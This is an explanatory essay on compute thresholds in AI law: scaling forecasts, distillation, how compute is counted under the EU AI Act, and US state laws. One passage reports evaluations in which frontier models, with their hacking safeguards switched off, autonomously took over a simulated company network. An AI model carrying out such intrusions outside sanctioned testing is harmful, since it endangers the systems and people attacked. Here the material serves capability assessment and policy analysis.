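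A regulator may only need to know how good a model could be. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of post-trained models, most of them openly released. For each of six tests, they drew a curve meant to lie above 98 percent of the scores at any given amount of pre-training compute. At 10^24 operations, the curve was at 83 percent for a test of following instructions and 54 percent for hard mathematics problems.

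They then checked whether a curve fitted to one period's models held for models from the next few months. On four of the six tests, the share of new models at or below the curve was within two points of the intended 98 percent. Because only 2 percent of models were supposed to score above the curve, an error of two points could mean that twice as many did. Across all six tests, the share differed from 98 percent by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, which is a smaller improvement than a reader would expect from the word "predictable".

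The mathematics curve kept rising. Among models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. On a broad test of knowledge, it rose from 15 to 52 percent, and larger models kept a clear lead. A compute threshold based on knowledge would therefore stay meaningful for longer than one based on mathematical reasoning. Zhang's group compared the periods only over amounts of compute that both contained, so the check shows how well the curves hold over time but not how they continue beyond the largest models.

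Compute predicted the best performance achievable with post-training better than it predicted how a particular model performed. Before post-training, models trained with more compute often scored below models trained with less, but the highest scores after post-training rose steadily with compute. This suits the EU AI Act fairly well, since the Act presumes high capabilities based on compute but lets providers contest that presumption.

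Even within one company, the model trained with more compute is not always the more capable one. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Yet Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including graduate-level science questions. A compute threshold well below both models would have covered both, but one set between them would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5. A threshold meant to cover frontier models therefore needs to be set some margin below the largest training runs.

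### Forecasting when a dangerous ability appears

The American threshold of 10^26 operations depended on a forecast of when particular abilities would appear, if it was meant to mark the point where danger begins. Bengio and colleagues report that more pre-training compute still improves models and that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, so the general trend has held at least that far. But they also write that researchers "cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge". Their example is models that became much better at adding large numbers once users told them to work step by step. The ability appeared without further training, so nobody could have predicted when it would arrive from a count of training operations.

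The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It is the hardest network the institute has built, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over the network, but its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded without human help in every run they completed.

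The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the network also had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An attack on a real company would be harder. Still, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% between one model and the next, which is a very large change.

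Other tests show a more gradual improvement between the same two generations. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on complete attack scenarios was 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On a set of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, the rate rose from 17 to 39 percent, and neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

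Schaeffer's argument about scoring may explain the difference, since a network takeover counts only if the whole attack works. An easier network that the AI Security Institute built earlier requires 32 steps. A model that completed each step 90 percent of the time and could not retry would complete all 32 in about 3 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it would complete them in 72 percent. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete that network, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Steady progress on single steps could therefore have produced the sudden result on Zero Energy.

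Even so, the result would have been hard to forecast, because a forecaster would have needed the success rate for each step and the number of steps on a network where nobody had planned a route. The institute does forecast the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the projections again, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. These forecasts extend a trend over time and do not use compute.

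Outsiders also cannot connect the Zero Energy result to compute afterward, because no figure for the training compute of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra appears to be public. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research and major investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but its description gives no amounts. After GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI expected that "GPT-6" would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, but that does not establish how Astra's compute compares with Sol's. The new ability may have come from ten times the compute, or from better reinforcement learning with little additional compute.

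Even if OpenAI published both numbers, they would show only that one company's models gained the ability somewhere between two amounts of compute. A company with different data or better post-training might gain it with less compute. Officials can use a threshold above the frontier to decide when to run a test like Zero Energy, but no method in these studies could have predicted which amount of compute would separate Sol from Astra.

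## 2025 and 2026: Laws keep compute thresholds while their justification changes

The scaling laws behind the first thresholds describe only pre-training. Since late 2024, a growing share of developers' progress has come from training models to reason, using models to write training data for other models, and letting finished models work longer on each answer. Legislators have mostly kept the thresholds they chose in 2023, but the case for them now rests less on predicting what a model will be able to do and more on identifying the leading models of the day.

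### Capability from outside pre-training

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learn partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss what this means for regulation in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The study gives their opinion, not the Commission's. They cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of R1's compute after pre-training, a share they would not have expected a year earlier. In their view, the correlation between pre-training compute and capability "has weakened".

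Small amounts of post-training can have large effects. In one experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45 to 68 percent on a test of school mathematics after extra training on synthetic data, which is data written by another model. The extra training used about 2 percent as much compute as the original run. A single mathematics test is a narrow measure, though, and small models still seem to lack the flexibility of large ones across subjects. Models still depend on pre-training, but it is now a weaker guide to what they will be able to do after further development.

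Distillation weakens the link further. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations by the 6ND formula. If a teacher with 405 billion parameters also processes every token, at two operations per parameter, it adds about 8.1 × 10^24. The total of 9.9 × 10^24 is just under the EU threshold, even if training the teacher took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

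Inference compute, the operations a finished model performs when someone uses it, isn't included in the count. A 405-billion-parameter model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering uses about 8 × 10^15 operations, roughly a five-billionth of its training compute. Letting it reason ten times longer may produce a much better answer without changing the model's legal status. Erben and colleagues leave inference out because the companies and people who use a model decide how much inference compute to use. This is a fair division of responsibility, but evaluators then have to test models with large amounts of inference compute if they want to know what users could achieve.

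Inference can account for most of the compute used during training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, searching through possible continuations before each move. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move, while training on the result took about 10^11. A regulator who counted only the training step would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute.

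### What belongs in the count

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, whereas the EU AI Act uses a "cumulative" total. Lennart Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which now recommends a broad count and acknowledges that a year earlier "our recommendations would likely have been different".

Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's search meets the second condition, since the games it produced were useful mainly for training that version of the program. Generating ordinary synthetic data meets neither condition, because a developer can store the data and train other models on it. They admit that this exclusion is hard to reconcile with Recital 111 of the Act, which lists synthetic data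 generation among the activities to count.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, follow the recital more closely. Providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Activity | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
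| Generating reusable synthetic data | Leave out | Count, unless the data is public |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | Leave out | Leave out |
| Building a model from several existing ones | Depends on the method | Count the training of all of them |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |

If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants it to count the compute used to generate all 100. The two approaches can also give very different totals when a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parts for each token. The Joint Research Centre study would generally count only the largest part, or 10^25 operations, while the Commission's rule would count all ten, or 10^26. The study concedes that a developer could hide compute under its own rule, though it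 says no developer is known to do so.

Ordinary measurement error is much smaller. The guidelines accept estimates within 30 percent, and the study found that hardware-based and architecture-based estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average.

A broad count is harder to evade, since moving work from pre-training to reinforcement learning doesn't reduce it. But it is also harder to connect to scaling research, because the formula from Hoffmann's group gives no prediction for 10^25 operations split in unknown proportions among pre-training, reinforcement learning and data generation. A broad count is therefore a sensible way for regulators to find the largest projects, but a poor way to forecast abilities.

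### Finding the leading models

Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to find "the top 10-20 most advanced models" and advise against using them to track a fixed level of capability. In its guidelines, the Commission similarly interprets "high-impact capabilities" in the law as a standard that rises with the most advanced models.

Like any limit at the frontier, such a threshold requires much less extrapolation, because it works as long as the models with the most compute at a given time usually include the most capable ones. Officials can check this against existing models every few months and correct for exceptions such as GPT-5. For capable models below the threshold, the study relies on the Commission's power to designate them individually. That power answers Hooker's point about small models in law, but someone still has to notice a capable model before the Commission can designate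 it.

A limit set at a tenth of the largest training run would need constant updating, because training compute at the frontier grows four- to fivefold a year. After six months, the limit would be only about a twentieth of the largest run. The study proposes reviewing the limit twice a year and immediately raising it to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

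Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how fast the numbers will grow. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would put 30 to 40 percent of it into training models for release. They then divided this compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The starting figures are Epoch AI's estimates for publicly available models:

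| Fixed threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

By contrast, a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028 in the median forecast, with an interval of 6 to 35. That is close to the 10 to 20 models envisaged in the Joint Research Centre study.

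The number of models the EU regulates may differ from these figures. Some of the models will never be sold in Europe, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose models. Kumar and Manning also worried that the rules might cover companies that adapt someone else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* has since made that unlikely in most cases, because a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The count is also hard to forecast. Erben and colleagues' forecasts ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

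Even so, the forecasts suggest that moving to 10^26 would only delay the growth in the number of models covered. By the end of 2028, the higher threshold would cover more models than the lower one did in April 2025. A relative threshold avoids this, but developers would find it harder to plan around, and a leading company could influence everyone's obligations by choosing when to disclose a large run. The Commission can limit that influence better than outsiders can, because providers that notify it of a model above 10^25 must report their compute to two significant figures. It should therefore be able to follow the frontier without waiting for companies to publish.

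### The European Union keeps 10^25

Article 51(3) of the Act provides for changing the threshold so that it continues to "reflect the state of the art". The European Commission says it "must adjust this threshold when necessary". The Commission has to decide when a change is necessary, and it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold, since better algorithms are a reason to lower it and larger training runs are a reason to raise it.

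In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list. This is awkward because the less accurately compute predicts capability, the more the Commission needs good criteria for designating models below the threshold.

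Two months later the Commission still had not committed to a new number. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. The delay also makes it harder for a developer planning a large run to know which rules will apply when it ends, because officials might raise the threshold at any time.

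The EU amended the AI Act that summer through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed duties for high-risk AI systems and banned certain systems that create intimate images without consent. The compute threshold does not appear in its 47 recitals, which explain the reasons for the changes. According to the National Law Review, the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The threshold appears to have remained at 10^25 since then.

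The consequences of crossing the threshold did change. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A threshold that covers last year's models as well as this year's is a practical problem for a unit that small.

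Scaling laws have also returned to the EU system in two places, although the threshold itself doesn't depend on them. One is notification before training, when a provider has no test results to support an argument that its model will not be among the most advanced, so the guidelines invite forecasts of benchmark scores, "for example based on scaling analyses". Such forecasts are least reliable for new abilities, which the Commission has most reason to worry about. The Commission would be wise to treat an exemption granted on a forecast as provisional until the finished model has been tested.

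The second place is verification. In November 2026 several civil society groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check what providers declare, including their compute, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing hardware-based and architecture-based estimates, protecting whistleblowers, and asking cloud companies for their records, although about three quarters of data centers are outside Europe. They also suggest using scaling laws to estimate a model's compute from its test scores, and investigating models that score unusually well for the compute declared. But an honest developer with better data or methods could get the same scores, so officials can use this comparison to decide where to ask questions, but not to show that a provider underreported.

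### American states keep 10^26

The US federal thresholds set under President Biden did not last. In January 2025, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that used 10^26 operations to identify "controlled models", as Kumar and Manning describe. A week later, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and in May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework.

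The threshold of 10^26 operations survived in state law. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more compute than that. California, like the EU, uses a cumulative count. It adds the original run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law covers a developer once it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute.

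California added a test of company size. The heaviest duties, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Developers' duties under the law are mostly about disclosure, so the lack of evidence for the 10^26 threshold is easier to excuse than it would be if the law restricted training.

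New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which addressed the problem of small models that learn from large ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the revenue test.

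### Triggers other than compute

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators want to know. But they require a trained model, and their results depend on how testers phrase the questions and how much help the model gets. They are therefore better suited to deciding what a developer must do after training than which developers to monitor beforehand.

The number of users is known even later. The EU AI Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A user count can't identify a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, or one stolen before release.

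Developers can estimate training cost in advance almost as well as compute. Erben and colleagues see little advantage in a cost threshold, because nobody has settled whether to include salaries and failed experiments. They also note that computing gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a fixed dollar limit would allow about 2.5 times as many operations after three years. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, they would be 64 times larger by then, so legislators would have to revise the dollar limit too.

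A company's revenue in the previous year is known before training starts, and it doesn't lose its meaning when algorithms improve. A law that relied on revenue alone wouldn't depend on scaling laws, but it would miss a new company with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell. That is one reason to keep a compute threshold as well, as California does. A law based only on revenue would also treat a large company's small translation model the same as its most powerful reasoning model.
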